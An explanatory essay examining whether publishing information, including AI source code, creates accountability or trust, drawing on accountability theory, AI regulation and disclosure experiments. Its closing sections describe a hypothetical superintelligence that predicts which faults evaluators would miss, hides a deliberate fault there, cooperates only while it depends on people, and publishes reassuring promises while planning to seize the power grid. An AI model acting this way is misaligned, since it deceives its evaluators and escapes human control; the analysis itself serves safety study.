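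Open code made both discoveries easier, since Freund could investigate the suspicious program himself and tell others exactly where to look. But the two cases can't be used to estimate the detection rate, because they include only faults that somebody found. More effort doesn't always raise the rate either. Cryptographers have proved, on standard assumptions, that a published model can have hidden properties that no efficient test can find.

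### AI systems as evaluators

AI systems could make checking much easier. They can read every line without getting bored, and if a check takes very little effort, people have less reason to leave it to others. They may also be able to check programs that no human team can follow. But the public then needs a reason to trust the AI evaluator.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes an infinite regress. If one agent checks a proof or a program, a second must check the first, a third must check the second, and so on until there are no agents left. A checker that checks itself doesn't solve this, because an error in it may make it certify itself wrongly. The chain usually ends with a single human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that completely reliable verification is impossible even in theory, and that a superintelligence is therefore unverifiable.

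This argument rules out certainty, but warranted confidence doesn't require certainty. Yampolskiy himself says that more checking can make errors steadily less likely. Doubts about the checker reduce the confidence that its verdict supports, but not to zero. Suppose an AI evaluator would report 90% of serious faults if it were sound, but there is a 30% chance that it is unsound and would report nothing. The detection rate is then 0.63. If we start out 50% confident that there is no serious fault and the evaluator reports none, our confidence should rise to 73%, instead of the 91% that a sound evaluator would support.

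The regress is less of a problem when each checker is simpler than whatever it checks. Machine-checked proof might raise the detection rate for this reason. A program short enough for people to inspect can verify every step of a proof, however long, that a system has some precisely stated property. An AI evaluator capable of understanding a superintelligence would probably not be simpler than the superintelligence. People might find the evaluator nearly as hard to evaluate, and would have to judge it by its record. They could count the faults it has found in other programs, but would not know whether it would recognise a new kind of fault.

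Using several AI evaluators helps only as far as their errors differ. Developers train many AI models on similar data by similar methods, so the models may miss the same things. Suppose each of ten models catches half of all serious faults. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss the same fault only about once in a thousand times. But if none of the models could recognise 30% of the faults, all ten would miss at least that share, and adding more models of the same sort would not catch them. For these faults, the extra models would be like the followers of Goldman's guru, because they would approve the code whether or not it was sound.

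When the public hears that ten AI systems have approved a program, it needs to know who built them, what they were trained on, and whether the discloser supplied any of them. An eleventh evaluator that works differently, even a weaker one, would help more than another similar one if it could catch some of the faults that the ten all miss. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing, might raise the detection rate in this way by exposing faults that don't show in the model's behaviour.

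## How openness takes the place of accountability

An evaluator who finds a serious fault can announce it but usually can't make the discloser do anything about it. That takes a body with the power to demand an explanation, decide whether it is good enough and act if it isn't. A discloser that publishes everything may still answer to no such body, and people impressed by its openness may not notice.

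*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

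Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only handing out information. The consequences don't have to be fines or prison. In many countries an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can't punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting redress. An audit office may only be able to expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

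Bovens breaks the definition into seven parts. An organisation that simply publishes material about itself supplies few of them:

| Part of accountability | What publication alone supplies |
|---|---|
| An actor | The organisation's name, though often not who inside it made the decision |
| A forum | None, because the material goes to everyone in general |
| A duty | None, unless a law or contract requires publication |
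| Explanation and justification | Information, but often no justification |
| Questions | None that the organisation has to answer |
| Judgement | Whatever opinions readers happen to form |
| Consequences | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |

The trouble in the first row is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Decisions in a large organisation pass through many people and committees, and some of those people leave before the results appear. A reader of the published material can see what the organisation did but cannot tell whom to blame.

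If a newspaper takes up the published material and pursues the organisation until it responds, the newspaper becomes an informal accountability forum. Bovens accepts that the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras counts as a consequence. But the organisation hasn't accepted any duty to the newspaper and can wait for it to lose interest.

### When exposure costs little

Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questions the common assumption that transparency generates accountability. Transparency works through shame, and he points out that the shameless may not mind exposure. He asks which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability. Clear transparency gives reliable information about how an institution performs, while fuzzy transparency gives information that is unreliable or doesn't reveal how the institution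 behaves. Soft accountability requires an institution to answer for what it did, and hard accountability adds the power to punish it or make it compensate the people it harmed.

Fox's point about shame affects how much the public can learn from a decision to publish. A faulty discloser that would lose little by exposure has reason to publish even where checking is good. If it would lose only a ninth of what it gains from a hidden fault, publishing benefits it at any detection rate below 0.9. If a court could raise that loss to nine times the gain, publishing would benefit it only at rates below 0.1. Willingness to publish is therefore better evidence of trustworthiness where somebody can punish what the material reveals.

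### From a demand for control to an offer to publish

Openness can replace accountability without anyone deciding that it should. The replacement takes four steps:

1. People worried about a powerful actor demand some control over it, such as the right to inspect it, fine it or stop it.
2. The actor offers to publish information about itself.
3. The offer makes the actor look cooperative, and the demand subsides.
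4. Nobody sets up a forum, so the actor answers to no one, just as before.

Suppose legislators propose a bill that would let them suspend a superintelligence, and it responds by publishing its source code. If the release persuades voters that the problem is being dealt with, the bill may lose support, even though the code gives no one the power to suspend the system.

The anti-corruption centre U4 observes that institutions often respond to demands for accountability with more transparency, assuming that better information will let citizens, governments or markets hold them to account. This response can be sincere, but in *The pseudo‐panopticon*, Coombs and Holladay (2013) argue that corporations use claims of transparency about their social responsibility to give the impression of full disclosure. The title refers to Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates could never tell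 whether a guard was watching. The public supposes that the internet now keeps companies under similar observation, but often nobody is watching them.

Zalnieriute (2021), in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, uses the term "procedural fetishism" to describe how technology companies draw debate away from their substantive obligations and toward minor procedural questions that are unlikely to change the political or legal status quo. A company that sells facial recognition to the police, for instance, might publish its error rates. Critics would then argue about the error rates, and fewer people would ask whether the police should be scanning crowds at all or who could stop them.

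The evidence is weakest for the third step. A demand may subside after a release because people feel reassured, or because they have given up or moved on to other news. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study digital privacy, argued in 2019 that companies cultivate "digital resignation," the feeling that it is futile to resist the way firms use personal data. Resigned people also stop complaining, but they haven't become more confident in the company. To distinguish reassurance from resignation, researchers would have to ask the same people about their confidence and their wish for regulation before and after a release.

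The fourth step is easier to observe, because an organization with no duty to disclose can stop disclosing. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Users in the United States could protest, but in the European Union the Digital Services Act imposed legal duties on platforms of Meta's size. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings and gave Meta five working days to explain what would replace the tool. Meta responded by adding public dashboards for the European elections that June, one for each member state.

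Meta still closed CrowdTangle that August, but the forum could keep asking questions. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for such breaches. American researchers lost the same tool on the same day, but Meta didn't owe anyone there an explanation.

### Why seeing the code is not control

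Calls to open up algorithms often assume that anyone who can see inside a system can govern it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of this ideal, several of which explain how transparency comes to substitute for control. Transparency can be disconnected from power, so that exposing a bad practice leaves it unchanged and may only make the public more cynical. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because data is hard to trace once it enters their market.

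Transparency can also shift the work of oversight to individuals, who must find the information, interpret it, compare it with what other systems reveal and find people to discuss it with. A regulator with staff and a budget could do this once for everyone. If each user has to do it alone, most won't, and the company can reply that the information was available.

Even complete access to a system may not be enough to explain its failures. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and the engineers, who could see everything, couldn't say exactly where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford conclude that if people with a total view of a system can't explain its failures, the right question may be whether to deploy it, or build it at all. Anyone who reads published code can ask that question, but only a body with the power to require an answer can insist on one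 before the system goes into use.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. In machine learning, the decision rule comes from data, so the code may reveal the learning method but not the rule. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone has analysed it. A person selected for a tax audit can read the published rule and still wonder whether an official singled her out on a whim.

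Suppose a lottery organiser publishes a program that gives each entrant a random number and lets the lowest numbers win. Nobody can check the result by running the program again, because it will produce different numbers. The organiser could have run it many times and kept a draw in which his cousin won.

Disclosure is often not necessary because cryptography can prove a limited claim about a secret program. The lottery organiser could do it as follows:

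1. Before the draw, he publishes a cryptographic commitment to the program and to a secret number. This works like a sealed envelope, since it reveals nothing but prevents him from changing the contents later.
2. After entries close, somebody outside his control generates another random number in public, for example by rolling dice. The program combines the two numbers to choose the winners, so he can't steer the result.
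3. He publishes the winners with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that the committed program produced these winners from these entries, without revealing the entrants' personal details.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" to mean that the organiser fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. They propose methods for establishing this in the American diversity visa lottery, which allots immigrant visas by chance. They stress that a regular procedure can still apply a bad rule. For example, a lender could prove that it had scored every applicant by the same secret formula, but the formula could still be unjust.

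Somebody therefore has to judge the rule itself, usually a court or a regulator. Kroll and colleagues warn that these bodies are often poorly equipped to evaluate software, so the judgement tends to pass to outside experts or to the organisation that built the system. They suggest that courts appoint technical experts as special masters, officials who do specialised work for a court.

Judging a system also requires a standard. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* points out that with Heartbleed, the fault in OpenSSL, everyone agreed on what the software should do. When people disagree about the right outcome, as they do about credit scores or police scrutiny, an evaluator can study the code and still have no agreed fault to report, though a forum can settle what counts as one.

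### Accounts written for outsiders

A forum with powers can also judge badly. In *Called to Account*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill criticised the targets, league tables and audits that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals, universities and the police. She argued that the people in charge chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure, and that professionals responded to them at the expense of their real work. Professionals spent time documenting what they did that they could have spent with patients or pupils. The system was supposed to make them accountable to the public, but in practice they answered to regulators, government departments and funders.

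In Bovens's terms, these professionals faced a forum that could question, judge and punish them. It judged records that they had produced for it. A school could improve its record without teaching any better, and parents who saw the improvement would have more confidence without more warrant.

O'Neill proposes intelligent accountability instead. Institutions would have some room to govern themselves in ways that suit their tasks, and they would report without wholly standardised forms or relentless detail. Institutions would account for their successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. This returns the judging to people who can do it, but the public must then decide whether to trust them, and novices have difficulty recognising experts.

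Nguyen worries that experts who must account directly to the public will do only what outsiders can follow. Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to delay a release because some test results remind her of a fault she once saw in another system. Her colleagues would take this seriously, but it would look weak in a public statement. If the company has to publish its reasons for every delay, it can invent a more presentable reason, which is the deception O'Neill feared, or drop the delay, which is the loss of expertise Nguyen fears.

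Nguyen adds that some reasons make sense only to a community with a shared history, and its members may lose that understanding if they must always speak in terms everyone accepts. He doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret, because transparency does expose corruption and bias. He thinks people need both trust and transparency and can only compromise between them.

A forum of specialists could hear the engineer's real reason in private, ask what the earlier fault had looked like, and learn more than the public would from any statement. But its members may share the engineer's training and blind spots, or owe favours to her employer, and outsiders could not easily tell. One compromise is to publish the forum's verdicts but not everything it heard.

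### What recent AI rules create

Governments and companies adopted several sets of rules for advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. Much of the public debate about them concerned transparency, but the rules differ greatly in whether anyone can act on what developers reveal.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, and the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

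California has therefore created a narrow forum, in which the attorney general can ask a court to judge whether a company kept to its framework. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law gives no official the job of rejecting a framework that is too weak, and a company may weaken its own if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This resembles the procedural regularity of the lottery, where the rule must be public and consistent but needn't be good. Every large developer has to publish a framework, so publishing one is no evidence that a developer is trustworthy.

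Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor with inside access can raise the detection rate more than publication can, because the developer has less control over what she sees than over what it releases. But an auditor who only writes a report isn't a forum, and her report can reassure the public without making the developer accountable. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from its other work for the company than from the audit. How much audits make AI developers accountable depends on who picks and pays the auditor, whether officials receive the full findings, and whether they can punish a developer for them.

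The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. If developers of the most capable models sign the code's safety chapter, they send their risk frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

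The Act gives the Commission almost everything on Bovens's list. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes a company more accountable in Europe than in California, though the European public may see less of its safety work. Whether this justifies more confidence depends on how competently the Commission uses its powers, and it has had little time to show that.

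The White House accord of September 2026 created no body that can compel companies to answer questions or penalise them. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it. An overseer could question companies and publicly criticise their answers, which publication alone doesn't provide. But without a law, the overseer couldn't make a company reply, and a company that ignored its own auditor would face only embarrassment. The signing ceremony may still have raised public confidence, because it looked like the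 creation of a forum that could hold companies to account.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised their criteria, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

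The index has some features of a forum, because its researchers ask companies for information and publish a judgement. But a company can decline to answer, and the only penalty is a low rank. The low scores suggest that few companies fear this. A high score doesn't establish that a company is trustworthy either, because the index measures what the company discloses rather than what it does. A developer could fully describe its training data and energy use and still release a dangerous model, and nobody at the index could stop it.

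### Disclosure as a first step

Defenders of openness reply that a forum can't judge what it doesn't know. Bovens himself calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites for accountability, and describes public reporting as a first step towards making agencies answer to citizens. In *Does more transparency improve accountability?* (2018), a review for U4, Zúñiga reports that empirical studies have found transparency to be a precondition of accountability in some cases. She adds that the link depends on whether the two are designed to support each other.

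Publication can also change behaviour before any forum exists. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents used the detailed reports to complain or move their children, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. They were responding to the chance that someone would read the reports, much as Bentham hoped. This is a benefit, but it works only on people who care what parents think. Also, inspectors wrote these reports, not the schools themselves.

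The argument that openness leads to accountability is strongest where publication gives people the means to demand more. Brandeis's case for publicity influenced the American Securities Act of 1933, which required companies to disclose information to investors when they sold new securities. The next year Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court. Disclosure came before this permanent regulator, but it was a legal duty from the start, and Congress was responding to a crash that had ruined many voters.

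A forum needs information, but the information doesn't always have to be published. Tax inspectors see returns that aren't published, and the European Commission can demand documents from AI developers that outsiders won't read. A legislature could therefore create accountability by giving a regulator the power to inspect companies, without making them publish anything. Making companies publish would not create accountability if nobody had the power to act on what they published.

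Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator, which a private inspection can't do. A regulator may be short of staff or too friendly with the companies it oversees. If it approves a system and the published material contains an obvious fault, journalists and rival experts can ask why the regulator missed it. They need both the material and a regulator who has to answer, so an offer to publish is a poor reason to withdraw a demand for control. An organization that intends its openness as a first step can easily show this by supporting a law that would require it to keep publishing and give somebody the right to ask questions.

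## When disclosure fails to reassure the public

An offer to publish information can quiet a demand for control only if it reassures people, and often it doesn't. Researchers found that many of the governments, advisers and companies they studied gained little trust or lost some when they disclosed information. Some had revealed real failings and deserved to lose trust, while others had only mentioned an awkward fact.

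### What happens when governments open up

In *The effect of transparency on trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with 381 students in the Netherlands and three matching ones with 279 students in South Korea. The Dutch students read web pages about local government and air pollution, and the Koreans read about national government and identity theft. In one experiment the pages fully explained how officials had reached a decision. In another they described the good and bad sides of a policy, and in the third they gave clear, recent results, either good or bad. Control groups read nothing. Everyone then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

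| What students read | Change in rated competence, South Korea | Change in rated competence, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Full account of a decision | −0.93 | Not significant |
| Balanced account of a policy | −0.4 | Not significant |
| Bad results | −1.06 | Not significant |
| Good results | Not significant | Not significant |

Students' ratings of the government's honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in either country. If people reasoned that only a government with nothing to hide would open its files, the honesty ratings should have risen.

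Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that citizens in a more hierarchical society expect more of their government, and so feel more let down when they see it at work. They also offer a simpler explanation: the Dutch have a longer history of open government and were used to critical coverage. A comparison of two countries can't show which explanation is right, especially as the topics and levels of government also differed. The participants were students at leading universities, and the Korean groups were small. Because the control groups read nothing, some of the Korean drop may also have come from reminding people about identity theft.

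A summary of Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation, *Transparency and trust*, calls transparency a "hygiene factor", a term from workplace psychology for something people resent lacking but give little credit for having. In his experiments, openness did not raise trust, and could lower it if people were disappointed by how open the government was.

### The average effect

The combined evidence is slightly more favourable. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a meta-analysis of 436 estimates from 49 studies, puts the average effect of transparency on trust in government at 0.13, which is statistically significant but small by the usual standards of social science. The effect was weaker when governments disclosed material online and when the material concerned how they made decisions.

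Even 0.13 may be too high. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 20 of them had measured transparency and trust from the same source, typically by asking the same people about both. Cheerful people may give high answers to both questions and gloomy people low ones, which produces a correlation even if transparency has no effect. Only one of the 20 took adequate precautions against this. Of the other 19, 17 found a positive effect and none found a negative one. Of the 27 studies that Ripamonti considered reliable, ten found a positive effect, six a negative one, eight mixed effects and three no effect.

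Most experiments also combine the act of disclosing with the contents disclosed, and the two could move trust in opposite directions. A citizen may be pleased that the police publish their results and then dismayed by the results. Ripamonti separated the two by giving people descriptions of a police or sanitation department that varied in what the department disclosed and how well it complied with freedom-of-information law. Participants never saw the disclosed material. They rated departments as more trustworthy if they disclosed their finances, meetings or performance, and disclosing performance helped most. This is direct evidence that disclosure can raise people's trust even when they haven't evaluated what was disclosed, though the departments were imaginary.

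Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin had expected something similar when they told samples of American adults about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports that this had no effect on trust in government agencies, or lowered it slightly. The results may differ because Ripamonti's participants learned that one department was more open than another might be, whereas the Act applies to federal agencies in general and so gives no reason to think better of any one of them.

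### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

People can also lose trust in an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest, even when the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, call this the disclosure penalty. In their first experiment, 374 American graduates in full-time work chose between two lotteries, presented as investment portfolios. Portfolio A had an expected value of $17 and Portfolio B $13, and in a separate survey 93% of people preferred A. An adviser recommended A to everyone. Half the participants also read that he was required to disclose that he would get a $10 bonus if they chose A.

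Of the participants who learned of the bonus, 33% wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 14% of those who did not. They were also less likely to take the good advice, with 85% choosing portfolio A, compared with 93% of the others. The penalty persisted even among participants who had full information about both portfolios and could confirm that the adviser was right.

Part of this drop in trust is reasonable. Suppose half of all advisers are honest and always recommend the better portfolio, while the rest recommend whichever pays them a bonus. A client who thinks the bonus is equally likely to be on either portfolio should be 67% confident that an adviser who recommends the better one is honest. An honest adviser would always recommend it, and a selfish one would do so half the time. If she then learns that the bonus was on the better portfolio, her confidence should fall back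 to 50%, since a selfish adviser would also have recommended it. If she learns that the bonus was on the worse one, she can be sure that he is honest.

Sah and Feiler did find that disclosure can raise trust when advisers recommend something that costs them money. They call this the altruistic signal, and illustrate it with an emergency doctor who refused to order a neck scan that a girl's father demanded. The doctor explained that the radiation could harm her and that he would have been paid more for doing the scan.

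But the simple calculation doesn't explain all of their findings. Clients still penalized advisers who gave up a bonus, so the net effect depended on whether the penalty or the altruistic signal was stronger. The penalty also shrank when clients learned that the conflict came from something outside the adviser's control, such as a standard pay scheme. The calculation doesn't account for this, because a bonus is equally tempting wherever it comes from. Sah and Feiler conclude that clients were judging the adviser's character and assumed he had chosen to have the conflict.

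### Advisers who give worse advice after disclosing

In other experiments, clients had better reason to distrust advisers who disclosed. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

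Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the test with 97 pairs of people. In each pair, the adviser knew that a large grid contained 409 filled dots, while the estimator could see only nine positions in it. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The estimator earned $5 for coming within ten of the right number.

| | Adviser's incentive kept private | Adviser's incentive disclosed |
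|---|---|---|
| Advisers who gave biased advice | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| Average advice, above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Average estimate, above the true number | 14 | 100 |
| Trust in the advice, out of 5 | 3.48 | 2.98 |

Disclosure lowered trust, and the lower trust was justified because the advice had become worse. But it did not protect anyone, because the estimates were much further off than before. Sah and Loewenstein explain the advisers' behaviour as moral licensing, the feeling that having warned people entitles you to mislead them. Advisers might also have exaggerated to offset how much they expected people to discount their advice.

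The result reversed when advisers could turn the conflict down. In a second experiment, 63% of advisers accepted the conflicted payment scheme if it would stay private, but 33% did if they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people who came within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. When disclosure was required, advisers who had refused the conflict also got higher ratings for trust and honesty than those who had accepted it. In a third experiment with 248 advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when it stayed private, 16% when they had to disclose it and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose. Advisers who chose not to disclose knew that the other person would be told of that choice.

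This is a strong argument for mandatory disclosure, but it applies only where the discloser can remove the embarrassing fact by behaving better. An adviser can refuse a bonus, but a developer that must disclose that it can't fully predict its own system may have no remedy except not releasing it.

### People who admit to using AI

People also lose others' trust when they admit to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others who did or didn't say they had used AI in their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who said so, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using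 AI is not a legitimate way to do the job.

Being found out reduced trust even more than admitting AI use, so whether silence preserves more trust depends on the chance of exposure. If admitting AI use lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 25, a person who cared only about trust would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below 40%. Many people seem to have chosen silence. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it. People may therefore trust a silent colleague more than one who admits to using AI, even though both used it.

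### When a loss of trust is deserved

Clients can use Bayes' rule to tell a deserved loss of trust from a penalty for honesty, by asking whether people who disclose carry more risk than those who stay silent.

Suppose there are 200 financial advisers, half of them honest, and that 50 honest and 50 dishonest advisers receive a bonus for selling a poor fund. Disclosure is voluntary, and 40 of the honest advisers with a bonus disclose it, compared with 10 of the dishonest ones. Among the 50 who disclose, 10 are dishonest and have a motive to mislead, so a client's risk of choosing such an adviser is 20%. Among the 150 who stay silent, 40 are dishonest and have a bonus, so the risk is about 27%. A client who avoids advisers who disclose therefore penalises honesty and increases her own risk.

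Now suppose the law requires every adviser with a bonus to disclose it, and they all obey. The risk is 50% among advisers who disclose and zero among those who don't, so she has good reason to prefer an adviser who discloses nothing. The disclosure might be worded the same way in both cases. Sah and Feiler's participants read that the adviser was required to disclose, and some may have assumed that an adviser without a bonus would be easy to find. That would justify part of the penalty. But if every adviser in the field had the same bonus, changing advisers would not help.

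The Korean students who read about bad results learned something real about their government's performance, so their lower ratings may well have been deserved. A loss of trust is harder to justify when an organisation discloses difficult choices that any competent organisation would have to make. Ripamonti describes a Swedish experiment in which people lost trust in the health service after reading how it decided which patients should have priority. Every health service with a limited budget has to set priorities, so unless the readers learned that this one did it badly, they were punishing it for describing something that others keep quiet about.

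### When openness creates goodwill

Some disclosers gain from revealing what others hide. *Lifting the Veil* (Mohan, Buell and John, 2020) tested this with chicken noodle soup sold in a cafeteria. Some diners saw a sign listing the ingredients, and others saw a sign that also listed the cafeteria's cost of making each bowl. Diners were 21.1% more likely to buy the soup when the sign included the costs.

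Mohan and colleagues explain this by analogy with friendship. People tend to like someone who confides in them, provided what they share is neither trivial nor too intimate. Companies usually guard their costs, because customers could object to the profit and suppliers could ask for more money. A company that reveals its costs therefore seems to be taking a risk, and customers trust it more. In later online experiments, disclosure increased purchase interest only when customers thought the company had chosen to disclose, not when they thought the law required it.

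The cost figures might simply have convinced people that the price was fair. To test this, Mohan and colleagues looked at products with surprisingly low prices, where customers had little reason to suspect overcharging. They found that disclosing costs still increased interest in buying.

The diners may have been right to think better of the cafeteria. Few sellers would volunteer an outrageous profit margin, so a seller's willingness to show its margin is some evidence that the margin is reasonable. But the diners had no way to check the figures on the sign, and a cafeteria that invented lower costs might have sold just as much soup. The experiment measured what people bought, so it doesn't show whether sellers who disclose more are more honest.

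### What predicts the direction

Existing trust affects how people respond to a disclosure. Ripamonti describes an Irish experiment in which detailed information about the government's handling of the pandemic raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among those who didn't. The information should have moved both groups in the same direction if they had agreed on how likely a good or a bad government would be to produce it. They may have disagreed about whether the government was reporting honestly, or noticed different parts of the material. Readers can also be less critical of news they want to hear.

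*The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2014) reports an experiment in which people received good news about policy results that was either clear and timely or unclear and late. People who already knew the subject hardly changed their minds. Among those who knew little, unclear and late information made people who had trusted the government think it less competent, while clear and timely information made people who had distrusted it think it more caring. Clear and timely disclosure can therefore win over some sceptics, but the experiment tested only good news.

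The content of the disclosure matters too. A bonus and a cost sheet are both sensitive, but a bonus gives the adviser a motive to mislead the person reading the disclosure. Sah and Feiler found in preliminary experiments that volunteering a conflict reduced trust in an adviser about as much as being required to disclose it, whereas Mohan and colleagues' result depended on the disclosure being voluntary. Volunteering information seems to earn goodwill when the information itself isn't a reason for suspicion.

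Openness also creates less goodwill as it becomes common. A cafeteria stands out if it is the only one posting its costs, but the effect would probably fade as rivals copied it.

Rivals can also dispute a disclosure. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that when political leaders agree, people who follow the news tend to move together, and when leaders disagree, people follow the side they already favour. If the same pattern holds for companies, public confidence might rise widely when competitors, regulators and researchers all accept a disclosure, and open disagreement would probably split the public along existing lines. A rival's objection is weak evidence of a fault if the rival would have attacked any disclosure.

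### How much people trust AI to begin with

AI companies that publish to reassure people start from low trust in many countries. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts include many of the people the public would depend on to evaluate a disclosure.

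In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI (57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones), but 66% used it regularly. Many people rely on AI systems without trusting them, much as Baier's shoppers went on buying food, so use of a system is weak evidence that a disclosure has reassured anyone.

These figures suggest that a major disclosure by an AI company would get a mixed reception at first. Most people know little about how the systems work, so a short, clear statement of good intentions might win over some of the distrustful. The low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that openness is still uncommon enough to earn a company credit. But a company that admitted to serious risks could be penalized when a less candid rival would not be, and rivals and critics would have reasons to dispute whatever it published.

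The average level of confidence could hide most of this. Suppose 40% of the public trusts the company and becomes 9 points more confident after the release, while the other 60% becomes 6 points less confident. A poll that reported only the average would show no change.

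## What a superintelligence's disclosure would add

A company that publishes confusing accounts still has to worry that accountants could work them out, and a ministry that releases a million documents is no smarter than the journalists who search them. But the superintelligence in the opening case, which publishes its source code and a short statement of its values, would understand its evaluators far better than they understood it.

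### A discloser that can predict its evaluators

People can learn everything they need to know about a simple program from its code. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives the example of a noughts and crosses program that never learns. He puts a superintelligence that keeps improving itself at the other extreme. He also quotes Worley's definition of aligning an AI with human values, which requires that the AI learn people's values and that people know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. A superintelligence could learn human values perfectly while people still lacked good grounds to believe it had.

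A company can only guess how readers will take its annual report, but a superintelligence might predict how particular people, including its evaluators, would read its material and tailor it to them. Suppose evaluators find 30% of the serious faults in large programs. If the superintelligence can predict which faults they would find, it can make sure its own fault is one they would miss, so they won't find it. Their record with other programs would then overstate their chance of finding this fault. The superintelligence couldn't do this with a fault it didn't know it had, so evaluators might be more likely to find an accidental fault from training than a deliberate deception.

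The public usually judges a discloser partly by its past conduct, but no superintelligence has a record. The conduct of weaker systems is a poor substitute, because an AI that still needs people to supply its electricity and chips has a reason to behave well whatever its values. If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems both cooperate for as long as it benefits them, years of good conduct don't change the odds that a system is trustworthy, just as two years of useful work on xz did not show that Jia Tan was honest.

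Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to work out when an AI stops gaining from cooperation with people. In the model, people and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI can gain from a deal that leaves people as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need. Their leverage consists of the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them and the losses they could impose if cooperation broke down, relative to what the AI could produce.

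Suppose people need 20% of the resources. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without people's work, and they could impose a further 10% loss, their leverage is 40% and a deal is possible. Once the AI can do everything itself, their leverage is 10% and the AI has no reason to leave them what they need. Mohseni assumes that leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable, but doesn't claim to have proved it. If the assumption is right, an AI's record from the years when it needed people is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

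### Two releases that look the same

A trustworthy superintelligence could publish a statement promising never to seize control and always to accept correction, but one planning to take over the power grid once nobody can stop it could publish the same statement.

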